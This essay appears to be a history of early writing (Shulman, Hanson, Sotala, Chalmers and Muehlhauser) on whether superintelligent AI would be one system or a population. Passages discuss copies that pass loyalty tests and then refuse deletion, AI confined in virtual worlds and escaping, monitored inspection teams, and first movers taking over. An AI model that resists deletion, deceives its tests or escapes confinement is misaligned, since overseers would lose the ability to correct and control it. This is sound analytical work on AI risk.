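This procedure keeps values stable but does not make them shared. A selfish emulation restored every hour is just as selfish each time, so the procedure's success depends on choosing the right state to save. The testing in the second step is meant to ensure this, but it has to detect a copy that would behave loyally in every test and then refuse deletion.

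### What the group gains

The simplest gain comes from avoiding the work people lose to sleep, fatigue, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could store one member at a moment of peak productivity, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done, a fate self-concerned emulations would prefer to escape. Shulman estimated that this method might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the emulation could first learn what it needed, and the group would then save its new state and copy that for the subtasks.

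He expected larger gains from training. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

Whoever pays to improve a worker needs to make a profit, and unlimited copying would destroy that profit by driving wages down to the cost of hardware. A firm would need patents and police to stop others from pirating its improved worker. Members of a superorganism could instead refrain from making too many copies. Some of Hanson's copy families would need a formal agreement to do the same, but superorganism members who share stable values would not need a court to enforce the limit.

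Superorganisms would then outcompete ordinary emulations. Suppose the hardware to run one emulation rents for $1.00 a day, and ordinary emulations earn the same amount. If each member of a superorganism earns $1.10 a day, the group can offer $1.05 for the hardware and still make a profit. Ordinary emulations cannot match that offer, so they lose their hardware. A government could forbid this, but with economies doubling in weeks, its country would soon fall behind one that allowed it.

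Shulman also argued that two hostile superorganisms would be in a very dangerous position, because the threat of retaliation would deter neither of them. In his example, a first strike would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned people would face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new hardware with the spoils.

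These arguments give superorganisms an advantage over individuals but not over each other, because every superorganism can save its peak states and delete its failures. One lineage might still pull ahead if the improvements it discovered worked only on its own members. Shulman thought that some methods would depend on the quirks of a particular mind and others would transfer to unrelated emulations. The number of surviving lineages would depend on the mix of the two, which he did not estimate.

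Shulman's argument about emulations also applies to any other intelligent software that could be copied easily, as he argued in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010). If designers could give such software the right motives from the start, they might not need to search for people with unusual views about death.

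### Copy clans and perfect cooperation

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter that surveys the case for expecting superintelligence, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) called a set of AI copies or near-copies a "copy clan" and gave two examples of what copying does.

In one scenario, an AI becomes 10 percent better than other AIs at earning money from each dollar of rented hardware. When a person gains a skill, only one worker improves, but the improved AI can replace the others on all the hardware, making every copy 10 percent more efficient. As in the earlier rent calculation, this advantage could quickly make the population uniform, but it would not make the population one agent. If a hundred rival firms all license the best AI, each firm's copies work for that firm.

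The second example is about a clan that does share goals. A person whose salary rises a hundredfold cannot buy a hundred times as many working hours in a day, but a clan can rent a hundred times as much hardware, run more copies, and invest what they earn in still more. Muehlhauser and Salamon added the condition that the work can be done in parallel. If 5 percent of a job has to be done in sequence, a hundred copies finish it only about 17 times as fast as one. The clan's advantage also depends on its shared goals, which the example assumes.

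Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, was more explicit about that assumption. He calculated that a mind no better at hacking than the best malware authors of the day might spread itself to 12,000 copies if personal computers became a hundred times as powerful. Whether 12,000 copies are stronger than one depends on whether they cooperate. In large human groups, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Minds without self-interest would not have this problem. Sotala wrote that identical minds with the same goal system could cooperate perfectly, with no losses to defection or enforcement. Copies would also misunderstand each other less, since they use the same concepts.

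But copying alone does not produce this perfect cooperation, though somebody might build it. Sotala made the same point about emulations, which might cooperate no better than people do now. In that case, copying could even be a disadvantage to them, because they would bid down one another's wages and fail to pool their collective wealth.

### Merged minds

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and the computer scientist Harri Valpola described a more radical way to turn many minds into one. They observed that earlier authors had mostly assumed that emulations, even copied ones, would remain basically separate. Their argument started from the brain's two hemispheres, which are connected by 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. They read the evidence as showing that cutting these fibres leaves two minds, and reasoned that adding similar connections between two brains might leave one.

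Merging the minds of living people would take a brain implant with millions of connections, and the implants of the time had about a hundred. Merging emulations might be ordinary programming. If Albert and Bob are emulations running on the same computer, connecting a neuron in Albert to a neuron in Bob may be no different in kind from connecting two neurons in Albert. The merged mind would have the knowledge of both, and it might have one stream of conscious thought or several, depending on the design.

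Copies begin with the same goals, though their goals may diverge later. Merging is more relevant to rivals because it can combine minds that began with different goals. Sotala and Valpola gave the example of a mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests and another that wants to protect Sweden's. The two minds could merge into one that pursues both aims, like an alliance except that neither party can betray it afterwards.

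The same article gives reasons to doubt that last claim. Two minds might merge because both want to promote communism, then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and wish to split again. An enemy might also build a flawed mind on purpose and send it to join. Each side therefore has to trust the other before the merger, when rivals trust each other least. Many minds would also refuse because they want to keep their identities or their secrets. Sotala and Valpola replied that minds willing to merge might outcompete those that refused, so reluctance could become rare.

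If several merged minds traded memories until they all had nearly the same knowledge, only their ultimate goals would distinguish them. Sotala and Valpola suggested that it might then make more sense to count the goals than the minds.

### How far loyalty reaches

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2011. He observed that, in both evolution and human organisations, loyalty seems to get harder to maintain as groups grow. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. He added that even perfectly matched values do not guarantee good coordination, since people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Hanson thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours.

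He also objected that constant replacement interferes with learning. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge back into one mind. If the group keeps only one version, that worker will be adequate at everything but worse at each job than a specialist.

This is a serious problem for an engineer who needs a year to understand a factory. Shulman's group could save a new state at the end of the year, but a year is long enough for values to change, so the group would have to test the engineer again. It matters much less for a guard or an inspector who does the same short job every day. A superorganism might therefore let its specialists' values drift and have freshly restored copies watch them, as long as the watchers could understand what the specialists were doing.

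Hanson's other main objection was that property and contracts would provide most of the same gains more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer support itself. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other people's copies, and applying the same rights within a family would take little extra effort. This argument is convincing for ordinary work but less so for war and agreements between states, where there is no court above the parties. Those cases matter most for whether the world ends up with a single authority.

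### From a population to a singleton

A population of copies becomes a singleton only if something can make and enforce decisions for all of it. One clan of copies might achieve this by driving out every other clan, in the market or by force, and then staying united. It would need a lasting advantage over other clans as well as individuals, and a defence against drift that works even for copies that specialise. If several clans survive, they are several agents, however many copies each contains. Sotala thought that coalitions of digital minds might keep each other in check until something broke the balance.

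Shulman also explained how rival clans could form a singleton by treaty. I. J. Good had supposed that an American and a Russian machine would "presumably" decide to merge. Shulman imagined two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. They want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. So they form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Each team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering and whose code anyone can read. Each member has its own way to alert the world to a violation. The team's outgoing messages are public and too short to hide a code. The two sides regularly restore the team to its saved state, so that the inspectors forget whatever else they have seen.

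With enough such teams, many superorganisms could bind themselves to common rules. They would then form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although they would still have different aims. The scheme addresses the inspectors' loyalty well, but the inspectors must also find every computer that matters, and one hidden data centre could hold an army. Each side must also trust the chips that the team runs on, and being able to read the team's code does not guarantee that the chips are trustworthy.

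Shulman thought that emulations would have a strong reason to try to form a singleton, a common authority over them all. Without one, a lineage that refused a risky change to its mind could lose its livelihood to a lineage that accepted it, and over time the winners might care about nothing that people value. A singleton could prevent this, but it could also make a tyranny permanent. Competition would also be changing the emulations' values while they negotiated, so Shulman suggested that people should select and test the first emulations for benevolence, before there were any lineages to make a treaty.

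## 2010: what Chalmers said about populations of AIs

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, brought superintelligence to a much wider academic audience. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, then published a long article, *The Singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Chalmers, 2010). *The Singularity* set out the case for an intelligence explosion as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. Chalmers thanked Shulman, among others, for comments, but the article has no section on how many AIs there would be. His remarks on the question are scattered through the text and footnotes, and some are hard to reconcile.

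Chalmers used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will soon follow, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ because each system can design one more intelligent than itself. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, disinclination or active prevention keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

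### A chain that can branch

Chalmers first described each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines, but within a few lines he was describing one machine that designs another. In the formal version, a human or artificial creator, AI₀, builds the first AI+, AI₁. AI₁ then builds AI₂, and so on in a single line of descent.

The premises require only that at least one system exists at each step. They would be just as true if every system built three successors, for a total of 729 systems in the sixth generation. Chalmers allowed for such side branches when he wrote that happy systems might appear in the main line of descent or among its offshoots. The chain supports the conclusion that superintelligence will exist, but not any conclusion about how many superintelligences there will be.

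Chalmers's vocabulary makes the gap easy to miss. He explains in a footnote that he uses "AI" both for an individual system, as in "an AI exists", and as a mass term, as in "AI exists". "There will be AI++" would therefore be true whether there were one such system or many.

### If the first AI+ wants a successor

The number of systems mattered to Chalmers's argument when he discussed obstacles. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might not want successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors would be against their interests. They might also be able to stop anyone else from building successors.

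A defender of the explosion could argue that a single AI+ is enough if it greatly values creating a greater one. Chalmers replied that this depends on the order in which the systems arrive. If that AI+ is the first, the explosion may well be inevitable, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may control it and prevent AI++. He added that the outcome depends on the motives and capacities of future systems, which are difficult to predict.

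The rest of the argument is mostly about what a system can do. The existence of other systems doesn't remove a system's ability to design a better one, but those other systems may prevent it from using that ability.

Suppose that each AI+ independently has a 5 percent chance of wanting to build a successor. With fifty of them, the chance that at least one wants to is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If no AI+ can restrain another, a larger population therefore makes an explosion much more likely. If a majority can restrain a minority, an explosion is very unlikely with a population of fifty, because on average only two or three would want a successor. If the fifty are copies with the same motives, either all of them want a successor or none does, so the chance is 5 percent, the same as with a single AI+.

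Chalmers's first AI+ needs only to arrive before any rivals that could stop it, a much weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's, whose first mover has to be powerful enough to stop its rivals. People might still be able to stop the first AI+, though. Like Good, Chalmers set the standard by comparing a machine with one person, so an AI+ might be weaker than the company that owns it. He also thought that people could probably observe early AI+ systems inside a simulated world for a while without giving them control over the real one, although they could not hold an AI++ that wanted to leave. An explosion would therefore be inevitable only if the first AI+'s builders let it build a successor or failed to stop it.

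Blocking the path would also require the other AI+ systems to keep watching for as long as anyone had the means to build AI++. If they did this everywhere and indefinitely, they would look a lot like a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though they were many separate minds.

Chalmers called one especially bad case a "singularity bomb". This is an AI+ designed to value the destruction of the planet, or of some population, above everything else. Its second aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one succeeds. Other AI+ systems might contain it, if they existed in time.

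### The cadets' argument

Chalmers doubted that laws, money or military force could hold back AI indefinitely. In a footnote, he described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States Army's academy, whether the American military or government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an AI arms race once people understood the stakes. On this reasoning, the American government would see some risk in its own AI+ but far more in Chinese AI+.

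Having several states involved makes prevention less likely because they race each other, but Chalmers thought that having several AI+ systems might make prevention possible because they would police each other. It is not obvious why AI+ systems would behave so differently from states. An AI+ that discovered a rival's plan for a successor could reason as the cadets did and decide that, if somebody is going to build AI++, it had better have the right values, by which the AI+ would mean its own. Blocking would then fail even if every AI+ would have preferred that nobody build AI++. To succeed, the other systems would need the power to stop the builder and good reason to trust each other not to build in secret.

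The cadets' reasoning also assumes that an AI+ belongs to the country that built it. That makes sense as long as its builders can control it. If they can't, an American AI+ with the wrong values could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

### Ten thousand artificial researchers

Early in the article, Chalmers credited the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion", in which artificial designers run on ever faster processors and so design the next processors sooner. He added in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed what Chalmers called a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers.

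Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. Training the first one would be very expensive, but the next would be cheap to train because its owners could copy the contents of the first machine's memory. He thought building ten thousand duplicates should not take much more than ten years, and that together they would come close to the capability of all the world's computer scientists.

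He then modelled the growth of the combined community of human and artificial researchers. Let c be its size and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on machines. The model has two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx, because money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper;
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, because a larger community makes computing cheaper faster.

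Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, so a community that stayed at its starting size would halve the cost of computing every four years. The equations together give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. If each year's budget could buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices (R = 0.1), c becomes infinite in about 11 years. Solomonoff knew that an infinity like this usually means the equations have broken down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

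No machine in this model has to be more intelligent than a person, since all the growth comes from building more machines and making computing cheaper. The number of machines plays a smaller part in Chalmers's own argument. He thought that emulated brains running in large clusters might find a way to AI+ much faster than people could without them.

Solomonoff soon stopped treating the ten thousand as a population. One of his milestones was "a machine" with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and he added in an afterthought that two experts in one head are better than two in the same room. Scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine can share everything. He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive. This is a good reason for an owner to combine its own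 machines, but not for rival owners to combine theirs.

Chalmers also combined a population into one system in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on his original paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had allowed for AI+ but doubted that AI++ was possible. Chalmers answered that even if people are already close to the limits of what algorithms can do, "speed and population explosions alone" might produce a system very close to AI++. He asked readers to consider a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. A workforce of the same size and ability would have to run about 158 million times as fast to do this. Chalmers thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, and further still if hundreds of AI+ replaced the geniuses.

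Chalmers called this a "being", but he was describing the output of a large organisation. That is fine for measuring what it could do, but it is less clear that it would act as one being. The Manhattan Project had a single military command, tight security and a war to unite it, yet the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Hundreds of AI+ might be more united than that if they were copies chosen for loyalty, as in Shulman's superorganisms, or less united if they came from different projects.

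### Evolved programs and copied people

One route to AI that Chalmers considered was artificial evolution, in which researchers vary a population of programs, keep the ones that do best, and repeat. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that in his talk he rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligent AI and favoured evolving programs in a simulation. He was less definite in his 2010 article, where he doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out any of the other methods. For safety, he preferred to start with emulated or enhanced humans.

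Chalmers worried that evolved systems, having been selected for reproducing themselves, would not be especially likely to defer to another species. The same selection would affect how the programs treat one another. If they compete for places in the next generation, the winners will be good at beating other programs, though selection can favour cooperation too, as it has in ants. When Chalmers discussed the values of evolved systems, he wrote of creating "an AI" and of the final state of "a system", treating the population as a single product. But an experimenter could keep one winner or release the whole population, and the two choices would lead to very different worlds.

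Chalmers expected emulations to have the same basic values as the people they came from. But the same basic value can lead them to care about different things, since an emulation that wants to preserve itself may care more about emulations than a biological person does. He thought such differences would be larger if designers made several emulations of one person or altered an emulation's values afterwards. In the same year, Shulman described ways to keep copies united. Chalmers did not argue for his expectation, and he referred readers to Hanson's 1994 essay for the social and legal questions.

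Chalmers's discussion of personal identity also bears on how to count copies. Suppose somebody uploads a man called Dave without destroying his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, whose experiences begin to differ. Chalmers found it hard to accept that they are the same person, and thought an optimist about uploading would do best to say that Dave has split and in some sense survives as both. But the number of persons need not equal the number of decision-makers, since BioDave and DigiDave might run a business together for decades or go to court over who owns the house.

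### From warring machines to "an AI++"

In the introduction, Chalmers listed "an arms race of warring machines" among the potential dangers of an intelligence explosion, along with the end of the human race and the power to destroy the planet. He later suggested that living during such an explosion might be bad for people because of constant competition and instability. These remarks suggest a world with many AIs, but he did not develop them.

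Chalmers no longer mentioned rival systems when he discussed what values to give an AI. In a world with AI++, he wrote, "what happens may be largely determined by what an AI++ values". This could mean that one system will be in charge, or it could be a general statement about any AI++, in the way that "a lion eats meat" is about all lions. The difference matters little if every AI++ has the same values. Chalmers hoped that people could give their values to the first systems, which would pass them on to their successors. But he also warned that a crisis might force a system to build a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right, and that mistakes could occur at any step. If there were several lines of descent, such accidents would happen separately in each, and their values would drift apart.

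Suppose one AI++ has the goal of filling the solar system with telescopes and another has the goal of filling it with gardens. The outcome depends on their values, their relative strength, and whether they can strike a bargain and keep it. They might divide the planets between them, or fight a war that prevents both from achieving their goals.

Chalmers predicted disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values. He thought that even if the system was not hostile, but valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. This is convincing if nobody can oppose the system, but in a population of AIs it holds only if the others are unable or unwilling to step in. A few pages earlier, Chalmers had suggested that other AI+ systems might control one that wanted to build a successor. If they could do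 that, they could presumably also stop it from taking the resources that people live on, provided they cared about people. Perhaps by "powerful" he meant more powerful than all the others combined, but his footnote on Hanson's view that AIs should be law-abiding compares an AI's power only with that of humans.

Chalmers also asked what place people might have in a world with AI+ or AI++. He saw four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He much preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent through brain enhancement, or uploading followed by enhancement, and live as peers of the AIs. If many people did this, there would be many superintelligent individuals. He wrote that if AI+ came first by some other method, the enhancement might happen because the AI+ systems were designed to value it. A world with many superintelligent people might therefore depend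 on the values of the one or few systems that came before it.

### Seven maxims

Chalmers summarised his practical advice in seven maxims. Builders should:

1. start with human-based AI if they can;
2. otherwise give their AIs human-friendly values;
3. make the first AIs averse to creating successors;
4. go slowly;
5. create AI in virtual worlds;
6. allow no "red pills", meaning actions inside a virtual world that let a system out;
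7. let in as little information as possible.

None of the seven is about the number of systems. A builder could follow all of them with one AI or with a thousand, and they don't limit the number of builders.

This affects the advice on successors most. Chalmers hoped for a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which people study each generation of AI+ before allowing the next. If nine laboratories build systems that are averse to creating successors and a tenth does not, the tenth system can start the explosion unless somebody stops it. The other nine systems might not try to stop it if each is averse only to creating a successor itself. Their designers could make them averse to anyone creating a successor. That would give them a reason to act against the tenth system, but also against their own designers once the designers decided that the next generation was safe to build.

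Chalmers suggested that if a system in a virtual world turned out badly, people could slow its simulation down and work on different systems in different virtual worlds. Keeping the systems apart prevents them from fighting or plotting together, but also from restraining each other, so people have to do all the supervision.

Chalmers recognised that financial, intellectual and military competition might lead builders to ignore such constraints, but he largely set aside the problem of imposing them. He returned to it briefly in 2012. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued that people should never release a confined AI, even one they had reason to think benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it was presumably better for the first one to be benign. The benefit would last only if the benign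 system could cope with the unconfined systems that came after it.

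## 2009 to 2012: what the survey papers assumed about the first superintelligence

While Chalmers was introducing philosophers to superintelligence, people at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, were writing overviews of it for other academics. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) was a three-page paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) set out the institute's case and strategy. Two longer chapters appeared in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* is the source of the term "copy clan". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) is about the goals a superintelligent machine should have.

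None of these authors argued that one system would come to dominate. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a single AI and said so, Muehlhauser and Salamon named the question and declined to discuss it, and the two earlier papers do not raise it. All four contain passages about one system and passages about many:

| Paper | Many systems | One system | Treatment of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues | Billions of machines may soon follow the first | One machine might start the explosion | Not raised |
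| Yudkowsky and colleagues | AIs evolve, run as many copies and use up resources | The first AI able to do AI research may quickly become superintelligent | Not raised |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | A large population of machines drives the explosion | A Friendly AI might permanently prevent unsafe ones | Named and set aside |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | Several AIs might compete for years or decades | "The AI" has one goal system | One AI assumed, several set aside |

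The four papers are not independent evidence of what people in the field thought. Shulman, Salamon and Muehlhauser each worked on two of them, and all four cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

### One machine to start, billions to follow

Machine ethics is the study of how to make robots and software behave ethically. In 2009 it was mostly about machines between the robots of the day and people, which people would design step by step and then live among. Shulman and colleagues listed four assumptions that make sense for such machines but may fail for superintelligent ones: the machine cannot alter its own design, people are stronger than it is, they can test it in conditions much like those it will meet in use, and they can supervise its development at every stage.

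Because software is easy to copy, Shulman and colleagues thought that billions of superintelligent machines might soon follow the first. The copies could work on AI research, and each advance would make them more intelligent. They added that an intelligence explosion "could conceivably be initiated with a single machine". This is consistent with their expectation about billions of machines, which would come after the explosion had started. Neither claim implies how many independent decision-makers those machines would amount to.

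They came closest to describing a single dominant system when they discussed supervision. A sudden explosion could leave the superintelligent agent "free to enact whatever goal system is in place", which in context means free of human supervisors. They did not discuss whether other superintelligent agents might still restrain it. "The superintelligent agent" could mean the only one in existence or any one of many, like Chalmers's "an AI++", so the phrase is weak evidence that they assumed a single system.

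The assumption that AIs would be stronger than people matters more. While people are stronger than an AI, they can use threats and rewards to make it cooperate, whatever it wants. Shulman and colleagues thought that advanced AIs could plausibly impose their preferences by force, and concluded that AIs must intrinsically want the same outcomes as humanity. If there is only one AI, people have no other protection. If there are ten AIs of about equal strength, threats and rewards may still work among them. Three that care about people might then bargain on people's behalf with seven that don't. Enough of the AIs would have to share human values, as in Yudkowsky's majoritarian case, but perhaps not all.

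### Being first without being alone

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote mostly about AIs in the plural. They argued that superintelligent AIs might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that people would probably not survive if the AIs had better uses for it than supporting human life. This argument applies whether there is one AI or many. They also argued that AIs developing under evolutionary pressure would have values that favour reproduction, and would spend resources on that before spending them on humans. This second argument requires a population of AIs, because selection needs competitors.

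The survey papers switched to the singular when they discussed speed. The first AI that could do AI research as well as people might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. But it could do so without outpacing other AI projects. If safety measures take five years, the first AI takes one year, and two rival projects are six months behind it, three superintelligences will exist before the measures are ready, so the intelligence explosion would be sudden but not a local takeoff.

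Yudkowsky and colleagues ended by comparing human intelligence to the first strand of RNA that could copy itself, a crude replicator that was important in history because it was first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on future civilisations.

A first replicator matters because it has descendants, which can compete with one another, and not because it can stop its rivals, as Yudkowsky's first mover can. The first AIs could likewise shape the values of all later AIs without any one AI being in charge. It is unclear how much of the original values would survive, since descendants of a common ancestor can differ as much as wheat and the fungus that attacks it.

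The number of systems makes a large difference to the institute's main proposal, Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but an inspection might show that it was searching for winning positions. Similarly, programmers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, though not what it will achieve.

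But Deep Blue had an opponent, so before the match its programmers were sure of its aims and unsure of the result. The makers of a Friendly AI would be in the same position if it faced a rival of equal strength. A guarantee about its motives comes much closer to a guarantee about outcomes when no rival is strong enough to oppose it.

However, the 2010 paper as a whole does not assume a single AI. Its research agenda includes ways to prevent dangerous evolution among brain emulations, legal and social frameworks for them, models that draw on game theory and economics, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race. Most of this work would be pointless if the first AI were certain to determine everything that happened afterwards.

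### A population drives the explosion

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

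Good had compared his machine with any one person, but Muehlhauser and Salamon described systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole", so no human organisation could match them. One enormous machine could meet this standard, but so could a billion machines working together, each only somewhat better than a gifted person.

Much of what Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about AI's advantages suggests a population of AIs. Their colleague Steve Rayhawk liked to call AI "instant intelligence; just add hardware". Digital minds could multiply until they filled the available computers, and might soon outnumber people. Muehlhauser and Salamon also considered what would happen if software held AI back while hardware kept getting cheaper. Once somebody wrote the software, there would be a "computing overhang", with enough cheap computing power to run thousands of AIs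 or give a few AIs vast resources. Which of these happened would depend partly on who owned the computers and whether anybody could take them over.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also wrote that "a large population of greater-than-human machine intelligences" might produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid cascade of improvements. They called the "self" in "self-improvement" something of a misnomer, because an AI might edit its own code, build a new AI that runs separately, or join several others in designing the next generation. Such an explosion could happen across a whole industry, with no project far ahead of the rest.

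They then mentioned the debate over how fast and local the takeoff would be, and whether it would end in a stable equilibrium of several superintelligences or in a singleton. They wrote, "We will not discuss these complex issues here," and moved on to the consequences.

This was a reasonable choice in a short survey. They said at the start that they would not tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even when each step is likely. They looked instead for outcomes that many paths lead to, such as the evolution of eyes. An intelligence explosion may be one of these outcomes whether it produces one superintelligence or fifty. Their advice later in the chapter depends more on the number of superintelligences.

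One of their footnotes, which draws on Hanson's work, bears directly on the question they had set aside. Suppose that AIs do some share of the work of designing AI, so fast that their part takes almost no time. The human part then sets the pace:

| Share of design work done by AIs | Speed compared with an all-human project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 51% | 2.04 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

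Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that late improvements matter much more than early ones. The same arithmetic applies to a race. A project that is one percentage point ahead of its rival works 2 percent faster at the halfway mark and twice as fast near the end. Once the leader automates its last human task, its speed has no limit in this model. In reality, experiments and chip manufacturing would still take time, and the rival might copy the leader's tools. But if copying is slow, a small lead that hardly mattered for years could turn into a local takeoff.

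### Which conclusions need a winner

Most of the case for danger still applies if there are many AIs. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared people facing superintelligent machines to apes watching humans invent fire, farming and guns and then take over the planet. They argued that people could not negotiate with such machines, just as chimpanzees cannot negotiate with people. This argument depends on the gap between AIs and humans, and humans took most of the apes' forests without ever being united under one government.

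An AI with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and gather resources, because all of these help it reach that goal. This argument applies to each AI separately, so a hundred AIs would each have these reasons and would compete with one another for the energy and matter that people need.

According to the chapter, the central feature of AI risk is that an AI may incidentally destroy what humans value unless someone has specifically programmed it to preserve those things. This claim is more sensitive to the number of AIs, because a single AI would have no other AI to stop it. If there are many, others may intervene, so the danger depends on how many AIs care about people and on whether defence is easier than attack.

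Muehlhauser and Salamon went further when they wrote that "our first superhuman AI must be a safe superhuman AI", because people may not get a second chance. This claim depends on something like Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, at least for an unsafe AI. If the first superhuman AI were unsafe but too weak to destroy humanity or block its successors, a second team could still build a safe one. Muehlhauser and Salamon allowed for something similar in a footnote, suggesting that people might constrain the first self-improving AIs just long enough to develop a Friendly AI.

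Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim about Friendly AI is the clearest case of a conclusion that depends on one AI becoming dominant. They objected to safer substitutes, such as an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, because other teams might not be far behind and some would take fewer precautions. They thought a Friendly AI could stop anyone from ever building an unsafe AI, provided that it had "enough lead time".

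But the team that builds a Friendly AI has the same competitors as the team that builds an oracle. Suppose a Friendly AI needs a year to become strong enough to stop every other project. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the Friendly AI can win only if the rival's AI also needs a long time to become dangerous or the rival's builders agree to stop. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not estimate how long a lead the team would need or argue that any team would have it, so the sentence describes a possibility without giving a reason to expect it.

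Preventing unsafe AI permanently would also require monitoring every computer that could run one and overruling its owner. This comes close to a singleton, though several Friendly AIs could share the job. In a comment printed after the chapter, Hanson pointed out that the plan requires either that all teams agree on good values or that the first team stops the rest.

Muehlhauser and Salamon write that the race to AI "may even be a 'winner take all' scenario" in a list of things that might make AI arrive sooner. They argue that governments and companies would spend heavily if they expected a large advantage from being first. A belief that the winner takes all could motivate this spending even if it were false, so the remark gives less support than it appears to for the idea that the winner would in fact take all.

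Their main recommendation was to make progress on AI safety faster than progress on AI capability. This is good advice whether there is one dominant AI or many, but what counts as safety would differ. With one, it would mostly mean getting a single goal system right. With many, it would also include how AIs make agreements, how they detect cheating, and what happens to people when AIs fight. A "controlled" intelligence explosion is easy to define when there is one project to control, but if there are twenty, a team can control its own AI perfectly and still have no control over the explosion.

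### The genie has no rival

Muehlhauser and Helm were the most open about their assumption, explaining in a footnote on the first page that they would speak of a single AI "for simplicity". They acknowledged that several AIs might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and then compete for resources for years or decades. They thought the results could be even less predictable than those of a singleton, but they had no space to examine them or to cover AIs based on the human mind, including emulations. Leaving out emulations also excluded Hanson's economy of copied workers.

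Their main thought experiment takes the assumption to its extreme. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

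The genie is dangerous because it is powerful and takes instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. A machine meant to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One meant to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

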